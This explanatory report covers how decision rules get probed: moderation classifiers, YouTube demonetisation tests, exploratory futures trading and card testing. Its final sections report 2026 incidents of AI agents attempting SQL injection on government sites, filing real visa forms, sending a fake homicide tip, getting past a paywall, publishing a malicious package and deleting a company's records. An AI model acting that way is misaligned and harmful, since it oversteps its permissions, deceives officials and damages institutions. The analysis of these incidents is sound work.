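Content moderation, how online platforms decide which posts to remove or restrict, is closer to what an agent faces at a bank or an agency. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lost in Moderation* that a platform sends each post to a classifier, a program that scores how likely the text is to be hateful. The platform chooses a cut-off and decides what to do with posts that score above it. Some platforms remove those posts automatically. Others show the score to a human moderator, or send moderators only the posts that score close to the cut-off.

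Sending only the close cases to human moderators makes the rule harder to locate. Software answers quickly and consistently for posts far from the cut-off. As a search nears the cut-off, the answers start to come from moderators, who are slower and may disagree with each other. Gretta and Price analysed this harder kind of search.

Hartmann and colleagues tested the software part on its own. They sent more than five million queries to five commercial classifiers, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw. First they submitted texts that people had already labelled as hateful or harmless. Then they changed only the name of a group in a neutral sentence and checked whether the score changed, which amounts to a metamorphic test. Finally they estimated how much each word contributed to a text's score. The classifiers often relied on group names, such as "black", and tended to miss hateful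 texts that contained neither such names nor slurs.

The services made very different mistakes. On mostly machine-written texts, where any hatred was expressed indirectly, Jigsaw's classifier flagged 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. On longer comments written by people, Google's classifier missed 1.8% of the hateful comments but flagged 58.4% of the harmless ones. What someone learned by trial and error about one service would therefore be a poor guide to what another lets through.

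Probing on this scale was cheap but slow. Microsoft charged 40 cents per 1,000 queries, so a million would cost $400. For two of the services, the word-by-word analysis took two weeks of continuous requests, partly because of limits on queries per second. The researchers repeated the first two experiments about three months later and got consistent results, so the classifiers had probably changed little.

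The researchers also had better feedback than ordinary users, because the classifiers return scores, while someone who posts on a platform usually sees only what happens to the post. Even a perfect copy of a classifier would not reveal where a particular platform sets its cut-off or what its moderators do with the posts they receive.

### A company that changed its answers

A test by journalists shows how a company may react to probing. The Markup's *How We Discovered Google's Hate Blocklist for Ad Placements on YouTube* (2021) describes an attempt to find out which hate terms Google had blocked in a search tool that advertisers use to find YouTube videos for their ads. Advertisers could not tell which terms were blocked, because a blocked search looked the same as a search with no matching videos.

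The reporters inferred which search terms Google blocked from the data its server sent back. They first searched for 20 random strings of letters to see how the server responded when no videos matched. They then tried 150 terms taken from examples of content that YouTube prohibits. About three quarters of these produced a different, completely empty response, which the reporters took as the sign of a block. They then tested 86 hate terms and found that Google had blocked 28 and left 58 available.

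Google responded by blocking more of the terms, until only three of the 86 were still available. The reporters' results were accurate for November 2020 but soon went out of date. Google also made the server respond to newly blocked terms exactly as it did to gibberish, so anyone who repeated the test could no longer tell a blocked term from one that had no videos.

The search tool was also only part of Google's rule. A Google spokesperson told The Markup that a second check stops advertisements from running on some offensive videos even when the tool suggests them. The reporters set up a campaign on seven such videos, and Google marked it as eligible to run. No advertisements appeared in the three days before the reporters ended the campaign, and nobody told them why. A purchasing agent could likewise be misled if it treated a supplier's automatic confirmation as the final decision.

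### Testing YouTube word by word

YouTube shares advertising revenue with video creators. When its software classifies a video as unsuitable for advertisers, YouTube "demonetises" it, and the creator earns little or nothing from advertisements on it. Many creators who covered gay and transgender subjects suspected that certain words in a title were enough to get a video demonetised.

The Verge's *YouTube moderation bots punish videos tagged as ‘gay’ or ‘lesbian,’ study finds* describes how three creators tested which words led YouTube to demonetise videos in 2019. One tried about 15,300 words by hand in June and early July, or roughly 450 a day. A second then used software to test 14,000 words in 16 days. Each test video lasted one or two seconds and contained nothing that could cause demonetisation by itself, so that only the word varied. YouTube's decision took about two hours. The group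 reported that videos with words such as "gay" or "lesbian" lost their advertisements, and got them back when a neutral word such as "happy" replaced those words.

They also tested more realistic titles, and The Independent reports that YouTube demonetised 33 of 100 videos whose titles referred to gay and transgender subjects. This result is evidence against a simple list of banned words, which would have caught far more of them. The creators concluded that YouTube's software gives each video a hidden score between 0 and 1, which certain words raise, and demonetises videos that score above some cut-off. They thought the software had learned this from past decisions by human reviewers. YouTube denied having a list of such words, but said that it uses machine learning and that its systems sometimes get decisions wrong.

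A larger study, *Paying Attention to the Algorithm Behind the Curtain* by Dunna, Keith and colleagues, reached a different conclusion. The researchers followed about 354,000 videos in the summer of 2020, checking each page's code at least every two hours for signs of advertisements. They found no evidence that words in titles explained demonetisation. They also found no sign that YouTube demonetised videos about gay and transgender subjects more often than others, although only 740 videos in the sample were about those subjects.

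Both sets of findings could be right, because the two groups studied different decisions. The creators tested YouTube's first automatic decision, which comes soon after upload. Dunna and colleagues studied changes after publication, which affected only about 0.5% of the videos. YouTube's first decision can also change several times within 48 hours, so a result that arrives after two hours may not last. A one-second video with no content contains almost nothing for a classifier to use except the title, so a word that changes the decision there may have little influence in a ten-minute video.

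The same problem can arise whenever an agent simplifies its requests to isolate one feature. If it sends a bank a loan application with every optional field left blank, it may learn how the bank treats such applications but little about how the bank treats ordinary applicants.

YouTube made probing easy. In 2020, a creator could upload a video without making it public, receive a decision within 20 to 60 minutes, edit the video and try again. Software made these first decisions, so thousands of tests took up little staff time. A platform also judges mainly the video, which a creator can change at will. Lenders are more difficult to probe because they judge mainly the applicant, whose income and credit history are much harder to vary.

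### Where users drew the wrong conclusions

Boing Boing's *YouTube demonetizing videos where LGBTQ keywords are said* (2019) quotes the creators' caution that their list should not be treated as a list of banned words. Kingsley, Sinha and colleagues, in *Give everybody [..] a little bit more equity*, found that at least one creator planned to check every future video against the list anyway. Another left the words "lesbian" and "LGBT" out of the tags on a review of a film about a lesbian romance, in case they triggered something.

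Some of the words on the list may be there by chance. If YouTube's software wrongly flagged one harmless video in 200, a test of 15,300 words would produce about 77 flagged words that had nothing to do with the decision. Testing each flagged word a second time would remove nearly all of these, provided the errors were random, but Kingsley and colleagues did not try to repeat the tests. Chance could also explain why they found "audit", "bias" and "evidence" on the list, which might otherwise suggest that YouTube punishes people who investigate it.

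Theories about hidden ranking penalties are harder to check. Many users believe that platforms secretly show their posts to fewer people, which they call shadowbanning. Duffy (2023) quotes a creator who said she knew about Instagram's punishments only by word of mouth, with nothing "really confirmed or denied". Kingsley and colleagues interviewed a creator who believed, with no way of knowing, that YouTube penalises a video when viewers follow its link to Patreon, a site where fans pay creators directly.

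A creator's only feedback is the number of views, which also goes up and down for many reasons unrelated to moderation. Suppose a creator's posts average 1,000 views with a standard deviation of 500, and that using a certain word reduces a post's views by 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, the creator would need about 390 posts with the word and 390 without it. At one post a day, that would take more than two years, but most people judge from a handful of posts.

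Belief in a penalty tends to last, because a creator who avoids a word after one bad result never makes the later posts that could have shown the word to be harmless. An agent can make the same mistake. Suppose one order from a new address is slow because the clerk is at lunch, and the agent writes in its notes that new addresses cause delays. It may then avoid new addresses and never discover the real cause.

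Creators had long complained that YouTube favours large channels, and Dunna and colleagues did find that channels with more than a million subscribers lost advertisements less often and got them back more often and faster. Many creators also believed that demonetised videos lose viewers. The researchers estimated that growth in a channel's views fell by 11.8 percentage points on average after a demonetisation, but they warn that the effect of any single decision is hard to isolate because channels publish so often. They found no political bias in the decisions, contrary to another common theory.

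The theories that held up were about broad patterns across many channels, which creators could see by comparing their experiences. The theories about particular words and links depended on small effects that no single creator could measure well. Agents working for many customers of the same institution could pool their results and measure such effects far better, if their developers let them.

### What a duty to give reasons adds

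The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied to online platforms generally since February 2024, gives users much better feedback. Article 17 requires services that host users' content to send the user a statement of reasons when they restrict something for being illegal or breaking their terms. Restrictions include removal, demotion in rankings, loss of advertising income and account suspension. The statement must describe the restriction and the facts behind it, name the law or term the user broke, explain how to challenge the decision, and disclose what part automated tools played.

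Each of these items helps someone trying to work out the rule. Naming the broken term narrows the search, as a reason in a supplier's refusal letter does. Knowing that software made the decision also helps, because software is more likely than a moderator to give the same answer to the same post tomorrow. A requester could run a search like the bisection in the previous section and set aside any decisions that involved a moderator.

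An appeal can produce a second decision on the same post. Article 20 of the Act gives users of all but the smallest platforms the right to complain about a decision, and the platform may not leave the complaint to software alone. Someone who appeals against an automatic removal can therefore learn how both the software and a person judged the post.

The Act's greatest effect may be that creators can now learn something from not receiving a statement. Before the Act, a creator whose views had halved could not tell a hidden penalty from a loss of interest. Now, if platforms obey the law, they send a statement when they demote content for breaking the rules, so a creator who has received none can look for other causes. In July 2024, the Amsterdam District Court ruled that X had broken the Act when it limited the reach of the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch researcher, without properly explaining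 why.

Article 17 requires a platform to be as specific as it reasonably can, but does not list the classifier's score or the cut-off among the things it must disclose. The platform need not send statements about deceptive commercial content posted in large volumes, so many spammers do not get this feedback. Nor must it explain ordinary changes in ranking, such as showing a video to fewer people because viewers stopped watching it, since these do not count as restrictions. A platform may also try to meet the duty with standard phrases. In *Defaulting to boilerplate answers, they didn’t engage in a genuine conversation*, Ma and Kou (2023) interviewed 28 YouTubers about their experience of moderation before the duty took effect. The complaint in the title could also apply to a statement that merely cites a clause of the terms.

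All but the smallest platforms must also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission. Without sending probes, anyone can use it to see how often a platform applies each of its rules and how often it relies on software. The database does not contain the posts, so it cannot show where a rule begins to apply.

Under the Act, a platform that restricts a European user's post for breaking its rules also cannot lawfully make the restriction look like a lack of interest. This removes a defence against probing that Google used when it made blocked searches look like searches with no results. Google could do this because nobody had a right to be told the difference. A platform that wants to stop people from learning a rule from the refusals they receive has to change the rule or make it one that still works when people know it.

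## Have automated traders and fraudsters already learned from test orders?

Unlike the YouTube creators who published what their tests found, traders who learn from test orders have good reason to keep quiet, so the evidence has to come from records of their trades. In *Exploratory Trading*, Clark-Joseph (2012) used such records to study a very large futures market and found eight trading accounts that consistently lost money on their smallest orders but more than made up for it on larger ones.

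The market was for E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts whose value follows an index of 500 large American companies. In the autumn of 2010, one contract represented about $55,000 to $60,000 of shares, and about two million contracts changed hands each day. Prices move in steps called ticks, each worth $12.50 per contract. Traders can see each trade and how many contracts are on offer at each price, but not who is trading. The exchange gives the US regulator records that link every order to an account. Clark-Joseph used 32 trading days of these records.

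He classed 30 of the 41,778 accounts as high-frequency traders, which are programs that trade in large volumes within thousandths of a second and hold little overnight. They took part in 46.7% of all trading. He concentrated on their *aggressive* orders, which trade immediately against an offer somebody else has left waiting. Such an order costs half the gap between the best buying and selling prices, which is $6.25 a contract, plus a fee of 10 to 16 cents. The price must move about $6.35 in the trader's favour before the order makes money.

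Eight of the 30 accounts cleared that hurdle and also did better than ordinary traders who were active in the same 90 seconds. Their results depended heavily on the size of the order:

| Cutoff (contracts) | Average favourable move, orders up to the cutoff | Average favourable move, larger orders | Small orders as a share of all aggressive orders | Small orders as a share of aggressive volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
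| 1 | $3.8 | $7.7 | 24% | 0.4% |
| 10 | $3.5 | $7.8 | 55% | 3.1% |
| 20 | $4.1 | $7.8 | 61% | 4.8% |

Most of the orders these programs sent were small and lost money. Each account lost about $7,150 a day on orders of 20 contracts or fewer, equal to roughly 7% of its daily profit. Programs that trade this well would presumably stop sending losing orders if those orders served no other purpose.

### What a small order reveals

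In this market, traders can easily predict whether others are about to buy or sell. After an aggressive purchase, the next aggressive order is also a purchase about 75% of the time. Buying ahead of other buyers is profitable only if their orders push the price up, and usually they don't, because sellers add new offers as fast as buyers use up the old ones.

Sometimes sellers don't replace the offers, and the same demand does move the price. A trader can't tell which will happen from the offers waiting, because that depends on how sellers react to a trade. But the trader can buy one contract and watch. If new offers appear, the trader does nothing more. If sellers withdraw further offers, supply is tight, so the trader buys heavily before the other buyers arrive and sells later at a higher price.

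### When a probe pays

Clark-Joseph models this in two periods. Supply is tight with probability *u* and doesn't change between periods. In the first period, the trader may send a test order, which is the only way to find out whether supply is tight. In the second, the trader learns whether a wave of buying or selling is coming, which happens with probability *v*, and may then trade up to *N* contracts. The price moves by one tick if a wave comes and supply is tight, and otherwise stays the same. Each contract costs the trader *a* ticks, where *a* is between 0.5 and 1.

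Suppose first that the trader sends no test order and simply trades whenever it sees a wave coming. It gains 1 − a per contract if supply is tight and loses a if it isn't, so its average result per contract is:

u(1 − a) − (1 − u)a = u − a

If a is greater than u, this is a loss, and the trader does better to stay out and earn nothing.

A trader that has sent a test order can trade only when supply is tight and a wave is coming. Both are true with probability u·v, and it then gains 1 − a on each of N contracts. The test itself costs a on average, because the trader sends it before knowing which way the price will go. A one-contract probe therefore pays if:

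u · v · (1 − a) · N > a

Suppose supply is tight 30% of the time, a wave comes half the time and trading costs 0.6 ticks a contract. The left side is then 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 × N, or 0.06N, so N must be greater than 10. A trader that can follow up with 100 contracts expects to gain 6 ticks from a test that costs 0.6, a net gain of $67.50. A trader limited to five contracts would expect to lose money on the test. A larger test order would cost more and, in the model, reveal nothing more.

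If u is greater than a, the trader would trade on every wave even without a test, so the probe is valuable only for the bad trades it prevents. The condition then becomes v(1 − u)N > 1. With supply tight 70% of the time and the other figures unchanged, the probe is profitable at seven or more contracts. In both cases, the probe is worth its cost only because the result might change what the trader does next.

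What a trader learns from a test order can also go out of date. Clark-Joseph extends the model by letting supply conditions change between the test and the trade. If there is a 20% chance that they are redrawn, the trader in the first example must be able to trade at least 16 contracts for testing to be worthwhile. If that chance is above 57%, no order size is large enough. In the real market, waves of buying are predictable only about 200 milliseconds ahead, and the response to a test order takes 15 to 40 milliseconds to arrive. A trader that waits for a wave before testing may be too late, which helps explain why these programs would test so often.

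A trader in the model may pay for a test even though it can watch other traders' orders for free, because news may have prompted those orders. If good news arrives, one trader buys and sellers withdraw their offers for the same reason, so the withdrawal reveals little about how sellers react to a purchase. Suppose that news prompts half of other traders' orders. If a trader starts with a 30% estimate of the chance of tight supply and sees offers disappear after another trader's order, it can raise that estimate only to 46%, below the 60% it needs to cover its costs.

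Clark-Joseph compares this to a traffic light that turns green just before a car reaches it. A pedestrian can't tell whether the light has a sensor or whether earlier lights timed the car's arrival. A driver who has just pulled out of a parking space learns more from the same event, because she knows that no earlier light affected her. A purchasing agent has a similar advantage with its own test orders because it knows why it sent them. A rival's order may be delayed because of something in the rival's history.

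### Testing the explanation

Clark-Joseph used this difference between public and private knowledge to test whether the small orders were probes. He first predicted price movements from public information, namely the direction and size of the last four aggressive orders, along with recent changes in the offers waiting near the current price.

He then added whether the waiting orders had shifted in the sender's favour after the last small order from anyone. Every trader can see this too. Finally, he added the same yes-or-no fact for the last small order from one particular account among the eight. Because the market is anonymous, only that account can identify its own orders.

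If the small orders are probes, this last fact should help explain that account's profits on its later, larger orders, but not the profits of traders who didn't have the information. As predicted, it explained significantly more of the account's own profits and added little or nothing for everyone else, whether "small" meant one contract or up to 20. When he compared each account only with the other high-frequency traders, the difference was still significant at every cutoff except one contract. Some of those traders belong to the same firms, so they may have known what the account was doing.

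The programs also seemed to act on what they learned. For the same predicted price movement, their orders were 12% to 16% larger after a favourable response than after an unfavourable one.

However, the measured effect on profits was tiny, at less than one cent a contract. The extra gains attributable to the private fact covered between 4% and 33% of the losses on small orders, depending on the cutoff. These figures must understate the benefit, because they leave out the bad trades that traders avoid because of a probe, which don't appear in any record.

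Clark-Joseph simulated a simple trading rule with and without the responses to the eight accounts' small orders. Using the responses added gains about 15% larger than the losses on those orders, and more than a third larger under a stricter version of the rule. But the simulation pooled the responses to all eight accounts, which no single trader could have done. The evidence that these programs learned from their small orders is therefore stronger than the evidence that they gained more from the learning than they lost on the orders.

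An order can be both ordinary business and a probe, like the factory's order for slightly more bearings than it needed. When Clark-Joseph widened the definition of "small" to include orders of 25 to 90 contracts, which were profitable on average, the private information explained even more of the later profits.

### Could something else explain the losses?

A program might send small orders to return to its usual holdings, for example by selling three unwanted contracts, and accept a small loss in exchange for lower risk. Clark-Joseph tested this explanation by looking only at orders that moved an account further from its usual holdings. These made up more than half of the small orders, and the accounts still lost money on the smallest of them.

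Speed alone doesn't explain the results either. If the eight accounts were only reacting faster to public information, their own small orders would explain their profits no better than other traders' small orders.

Themis Trading's *“Exploratory Trading” and Momentum Ignition* (2012) treats the small orders as an example of "momentum ignition", in which a trader takes a position, provokes others into trading and then sells into the resulting price movement. In Clark-Joseph's account, by contrast, the trader discovers that the price is about to move but doesn't cause the movement.

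The records aren't enough to determine what the programs' designers intended. But a single contract seems unlikely to set off a wave of buying in a market that trades two million contracts a day, and only 1% to 3% of aggressive orders traded at a different price from the one before. These orders also differ from spoofing, which is illegal in the US, because they were real trades, while spoofers place orders they mean to cancel.

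Other research supports the idea that fast traders can anticipate demand, but does not show that they send test orders. In *Predictability in Order Flow*, Hirschey (2012) studied stocks on the NASDAQ exchange in 2009 and identified those that high-frequency traders had bought most aggressively in a given second. Over the next 30 seconds, other investors used aggressive orders to buy about 28 more shares of a typical stock than they sold with such orders.

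The pattern remained when he left out periods with news about the company, so the fast traders were not just reading the news first. It also remained when he allowed for other investors' habit of buying repeatedly or chasing rising prices. Some firms were consistently better at anticipating demand than others. These results fit the half of Clark-Joseph's model in which traders can predict demand, but a firm could do that by watching the market, without sending test orders. The evidence that traders use test orders still comes mainly from eight accounts in one market over about six weeks. Clark-Joseph thought that demand in share markets might not be predictable enough to make such tests worthwhile.

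### Card testing

A thief with a list of stolen card details doesn't know which cards have expired or been cancelled. *Card testing* means attempting small purchases to find out. A related attack, *enumeration*, uses software to try many possible combinations of card details and see which ones a bank accepts. Digital Transactions (2026) calls enumeration a reconnaissance stage, since the serious theft comes later.

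The bank that issued a card may see only one payment of a dollar or so, which looks like any other small purchase. The merchant sees the attempts made with all the cards. For example, a charity that usually receives 200 donations a day might get 5,000 attempts overnight, each from a different card, almost all for the same small sum and most of them declined. If the criminals spread those attempts evenly over 500 merchants, though, each merchant sees only ten.

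According to Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026), a company that carries payments between thousands of banks and merchants can still see the whole pattern, which no single institution could do alone. The defences listed in Visa (2025) include velocity controls, which limit how many attempts a system will accept in a given time. Visa also looks for cards that testers appear to have found and warns the banks. The test has already succeeded by then, but the banks can make its result useless by protecting the accounts before anyone steals from them.

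Blocking can also stop honest customers who mistype a card number and try again. According to Visa's *Biannual Threats Report* (2025), the company reviews the likely effect on legitimate payments before it blocks suspected enumeration.

Criminals now seem to be testing more and gaining less from it. In the second half of 2025, Visa blocked 13% more distinct enumeration attacks than in the same months of 2024, and losses linked to enumeration fell by 16%. For January to June 2026, Visa (2026) reports that enumeration grew by 35% in a year, while the related losses fell by 21.4%. Visa also blocked three times as many enumeration transactions as in the previous six months.

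These figures come from Visa, which has an interest in showing that its defences work and gives percentages without the underlying amounts. A fall in losses from tested cards also doesn't mean that criminals are stealing less overall. Visa says they are turning to easier targets, especially people they can trick into making a payment, and it identified nearly $1 billion of such scams in the second half of 2025.

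Card-testing attempts can rise while losses fall, partly because testing can remain profitable even when few attempts succeed. If a working card is worth $200 to a thief and one attempt in 1,000 finds one, each attempt is worth 20 cents on average. If defenders then stop nine out of ten attempts that would have succeeded, the value falls to two cents. Testing is still profitable if an attempt costs less than two cents, but the thief now needs ten times as many attempts to find the same number of cards.

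Most card testing reveals whether a particular card works, not how the bank makes decisions. But criminals also test the rules. Visa says that attackers now use AI agents to look for weaknesses and test payment controls, though it found that AI had made existing kinds of fraud faster and larger without creating entirely new ones. Researchers have also studied whether software can use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) to learn which transactions a simulated fraud detector will accept.

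### When the same methods would pay elsewhere

Futures traders and card thieves can both test cheaply, get a result quickly and stand to gain much more by acting on it. In Clark-Joseph's data, a one-contract order lost about $2.50 on average, and the trader learned the result in a fraction of a second. More than 95% of the eight accounts' aggressive volume was in orders of over 20 contracts, where they could use what they had learned. A card tester learns within seconds whether a tiny payment was approved and can then attempt a large one.

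Test orders at a supplier are slower and usually cost more, but what they reveal stays true for longer. Suppose each test order costs the purchasing agent $30 in cancellation fees and has a 30% chance of revealing a way to save $5 on every later order. The expected saving is $1.50 an order, so the test pays for itself on average if the agent will place more than 20 orders before the supplier changes its rule. A busy factory could place that many in two months.

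A family that wants to extend its house has less reason than a trader to run a test. A test application to the planning office might cost a fee and take eight weeks, and the family has only one house to extend. A developer that files 300 applications a year could apply what it learned from one test to all of them.

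## What have AI agents been seen doing to real institutions?

Nobody has records of AI agents' requests as complete as the exchange data that Clark-Joseph used. Most of what became public in 2026 comes from outside researchers, who found agents' requests in public web archives, and from Anthropic, which reviewed what its own models had done. Most of the agents in these cases were looking up facts or practising on websites, and none were trading or buying anything. Most of the institutions they reached were public bodies.

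### A question about school counsellors

On June 17, 2026, AI agents sent more than 200,000 requests, an average of more than two a second, to a US Department of Education site that publishes civil rights statistics about schools. The agents reached the site through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that can fetch and save a page on request, which left copies of their requests in a public collection. Cable and colleagues discovered the requests there, and the research organisation Transluce published their findings that September.

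The agents were apparently trying to answer a question from DeepSearchQA, Google's test of how well AI systems find obscure facts online. The question, which did not call for hacking, was which of four states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of racial harassment or bullying in 2017–18.

To get a figure from the site, a program has to supply three number codes, for the school year, the state and the statistic. The agents didn't know which code meant 2017–18, so they often tried the numbers in order until they found it. These requests were probes, but they revealed only how the site numbers its years, not whom the Department would approve or refuse. A researcher without a list of the codes might have done the same by hand.

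An agent that knows the codes needs about eight figures to answer the question, two for each state. The huge number of requests suggests that many copies of an agent were working on the same question, as happens when a developer has a model attempt each question many times.

At one point, the agents sent nine requests with unusual state codes in less than 40 seconds. They tried zero, a negative number, numbers that were probably too high, a blank, and two states at once in several formats. They then made a crude, unsuccessful attempt at SQL injection, which means adding database commands to an ordinary request in the hope that the site will run them.

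Cable and colleagues say the purpose of the odd codes is unclear, though they think one may have been a test for the injection. An agent may have been checking how the site handled bad input before attacking it, as a fuzzer would. But the requests would look the same if it was only trying to get the figures for every state at once. Programmers often try a zero, a blank or a list for this, because some databases treat such values as "all", and a successful injection would also have removed the filter by state.

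More than 10,000 of the requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", which suggests that OpenAI may have run the agents. Of these requests, 99.6% used the codes that the DeepSearchQA question requires. But only about one request in 20 had the tag, and a sender can write any text in it.

In a similar case at Library and Archives Canada, agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911 sent 899 requests, 13 of which contained attempted attacks. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute the requests to OpenAI, although the methods resemble those in traffic that they do attribute to the company.

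The researchers told the Department of Education about the injection on September 25, 100 days after it happened. A spokesperson said the Department had seen no effect on its services. In the same data, agents also used aggressive methods on many other government sites, including those of the White House and the Department of Justice. But Cable and colleagues found no case in which an agent obtained information that wasn't already public.

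### When an ordinary search fails

The school statistics case resembles three that *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) had described a week earlier. In each, agents tried to hack a site only after they had failed to get data by normal means. The targets were the University of New Mexico's digital library, a site called Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. The agents sent their requests through urlquery.net, a security service that opens web addresses and records what it finds.

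The attribution is firmer for the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute, which Cable and colleagues link to a group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed were its own. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded, but the records are too incomplete to rule out success. On the day the researchers published, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had got into several government websites, and OpenAI acknowledged its involvement.

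In an earlier search, on March 6, an agent escalated its attempts to get Thai drug-enforcement statistics. When a direct request failed, it tried a service that turns web pages into plain text. When that failed too, it put a small program of its own inside a web address.

By contrast, when the purchasing agent in the bearings example had its $12,000 order stall, it changed the amount to find out where the delays began. An agent looking for a workaround can stop as soon as one route works and may never learn why the others failed, but an agent mapping a rule has a reason to continue after a success, to find the point at which requests stop succeeding.

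Agents may have learned to escalate in training. The records show simple look-ups in November 2025, workarounds for access limits by March 2026 and attempted attacks by May and June. Cable and colleagues say this pattern is consistent with learning over one or more training runs but does not prove it. If a developer rewards a model for correct answers, and an agent sometimes gets one by evading a restriction, training will tend to make evasion more common. But the later agents may have been different models or had harder questions, and the researchers are less confident that the November requests came from the same agents.

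### Forms sent to the real office

Anthropic's cases involve fewer requests, but some reached offices where people read them. One of its models sent the State Department 20 applications for nonimmigrant visas, the kind tourists and temporary workers need. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) dates one application to May and 19 to August.

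*Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model filed incomplete visa applications on a US government website after practice environments had failed to load. The model seems to have used the real website as a substitute.

The State Department had processed none of the 19 incomplete visa applications when Anthropic found them, so the model had no visa decisions to compare. At most, it could have learned which fields the website's software requires. An official who received that many incomplete applications in one month might still reasonably suspect a test, because an agent could find out which answers the Department requires by leaving out a different one each time, like the charity's agent that left an optional section blank.

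ABC News' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) identifies the model behind the false homicide tip as Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. On July 18, the model reached a police website that lists unsolved murders. As an example task it had invented, it filled in a single form meant for people with information, writing as though it might know something about one of the killings.

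Philadelphia police didn't know that an Anthropic AI model had sent them a fake murder tip until Anthropic told them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the message was marked as spam and never reached the centre that vets tips. If it had, someone might have spent hours on it.

Most of the delay that the police criticised passed before Anthropic knew about the tip. The company discovered it on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and contacted the police nine days later. The first visa application, which the model filed in May, went undiscovered for longer. Anthropic notified US officials about it in early October.

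The police also objected to the deception. They said their safeguards had limited the damage, but an AI system had still posed as a person with knowledge of a homicide, in a case with a real victim and a grieving family. A purchasing agent can usually send test orders without posing as anyone but a customer, but at many public offices an agent can't send a test request without inventing an applicant or a witness.

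### Vote counts that Georgia normally sells

More details of the third case emerged later in October. Curi and Isenstadt (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*, report that a Claude model obtained vote totals that the state of Georgia supplies to the public for a fee. The model was collecting public data for a statistics project inside Anthropic. Without being asked to, it requested a token, a string of characters that lets a program query a database, and used it to get the totals from an online dashboard.

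The totals contained no information about individual voters. Anthropic's spokesperson said the model didn't enter the voter registration system or change any records. Georgia may have lost a fee, and it also faced a dispute over when to disclose the incident. Anthropic had told the Georgia secretary of state's office and the White House weeks before the story appeared. A source told Curi and Isenstadt that federal officials had urged the state to disclose the incident sooner and that the state had not.

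Georgia required people to pay for the data, but its software apparently gave a token to a requester that hadn't paid. A metamorphic test would find this kind of gap by making the same request with and without payment and comparing the answers. Nothing in the public account suggests that the model ran such a comparison, and it didn't need to, because one successful request was enough.

Curi and Isenstadt call the episode a training run, while the spokesperson described internal use. If staff wanted the statistics, the model was doing real work when it got around the fee, and the same thing could happen in a customer's office.

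### Anthropic's assessment and what it changed

Anthropic's October report describes cases in which models submitted sensitive forms, got around tokens or fees, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on their own web tool. The company did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The Straits Times lists the White House among the organisations affected, but Anthropic says only that it briefed the White House.

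Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins it had reported in July and September. In those, models in hacking exercises attacked real systems, although they had been told they had no internet access. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, and deleted records.

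The comparison seems fair as a measure of damage, since twenty unprocessed applications and a tip marked as spam are minor beside stolen credentials and deleted data. But the damage was small partly because other people's defences worked, or because nobody had read the forms yet, so it is less useful for judging what the models would have done at an office with weaker checks.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence". According to ABC News, the company means that a model that can't complete its task as given "works around a restriction instead of stopping". This explanation fits the Georgia case, and probably the visa applications if the model turned to the real site when the practice one failed. It fits the homicide tip less well, because nothing had blocked that model and its instructions didn't rule out submitting forms.

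The company shut down the automated test that had produced the tip, added a validation step to future tests and began changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. It also turned off live internet access for Claude in all internal testing until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such actions. This should prevent such tests from sending more stray forms, but it doesn't affect the agents customers use, which need internet access to do their work.

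Some evidence suggests that newer models are less reckless. For its September assessment of the break-ins, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The later models did so only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so the figures may not apply to real systems.

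### Which kinds of request these were

The table sorts the cases by the kinds of request introduced with the bearings example.

| Case | Closest kind | What the answers could reveal | Who or what responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| School statistics, year codes | Probing the agent adopted by itself | Which number stands for which year | Software |
| School statistics, odd codes and injection | Probably probing the agent adopted by itself | How the site handles unexpected input | Software |
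| Attempted attacks on the other data sites | Probing the agent adopted by itself | Whether a particular weakness exists | Software |
| Visa applications | Mistake during testing | Nothing about visa decisions | Nobody had processed them |
| Homicide tip | Mistake during testing | Nothing, as far as is known | The tip was marked as spam |
| Georgia vote counts | A workaround, with no clear evidence of probing | That the data were available without payment | Software |

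The agents that searched for school statistics were probably also in a test or a training run, since they were answering a benchmark question. But they were trying to find out how the site worked, so their requests belong in a different row from the homicide tip. A test can therefore produce real probes as well as requests that nobody meant to learn from.

No case in the table involves probing ordered by a user. Anthropic's October report covers the company's own tests and internal use, where there are no outside customers to give such an order. The table also has no case of an agent learning a rule as a by-product of honest requests. Such learning could be common without appearing in any incident report, because the requests would be normal.

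### Has an agent mapped how people decide?

None of the cases shows an agent deliberately working out a human decision rule. That would take a series of varied requests that people answered using their own judgement. The agents on the school statistics site varied their requests, but only software answered them. The State Department employs people to judge visa applications, but the model got no judgements from them.

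Some of the more serious incidents come closer to probing. To publish its malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 needed an account with PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It needed an email address to register, and it couldn't get an ordinary one without a phone number. It eventually found a free, disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI's list of blocked services is a decision rule that people wrote and software enforces. The model found an input that the rule allowed, but it had no reason to learn the rest of the list.

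In another of those incidents, an internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real. It concluded that it was using a complete copy, although most of the evidence it had collected suggested the internet was real. Anthropic thinks the model interpreted that evidence in a way that favoured carrying on with its task. The model later realised its mistake and stopped, but when researchers reran the episode from various points, it usually continued the attack.

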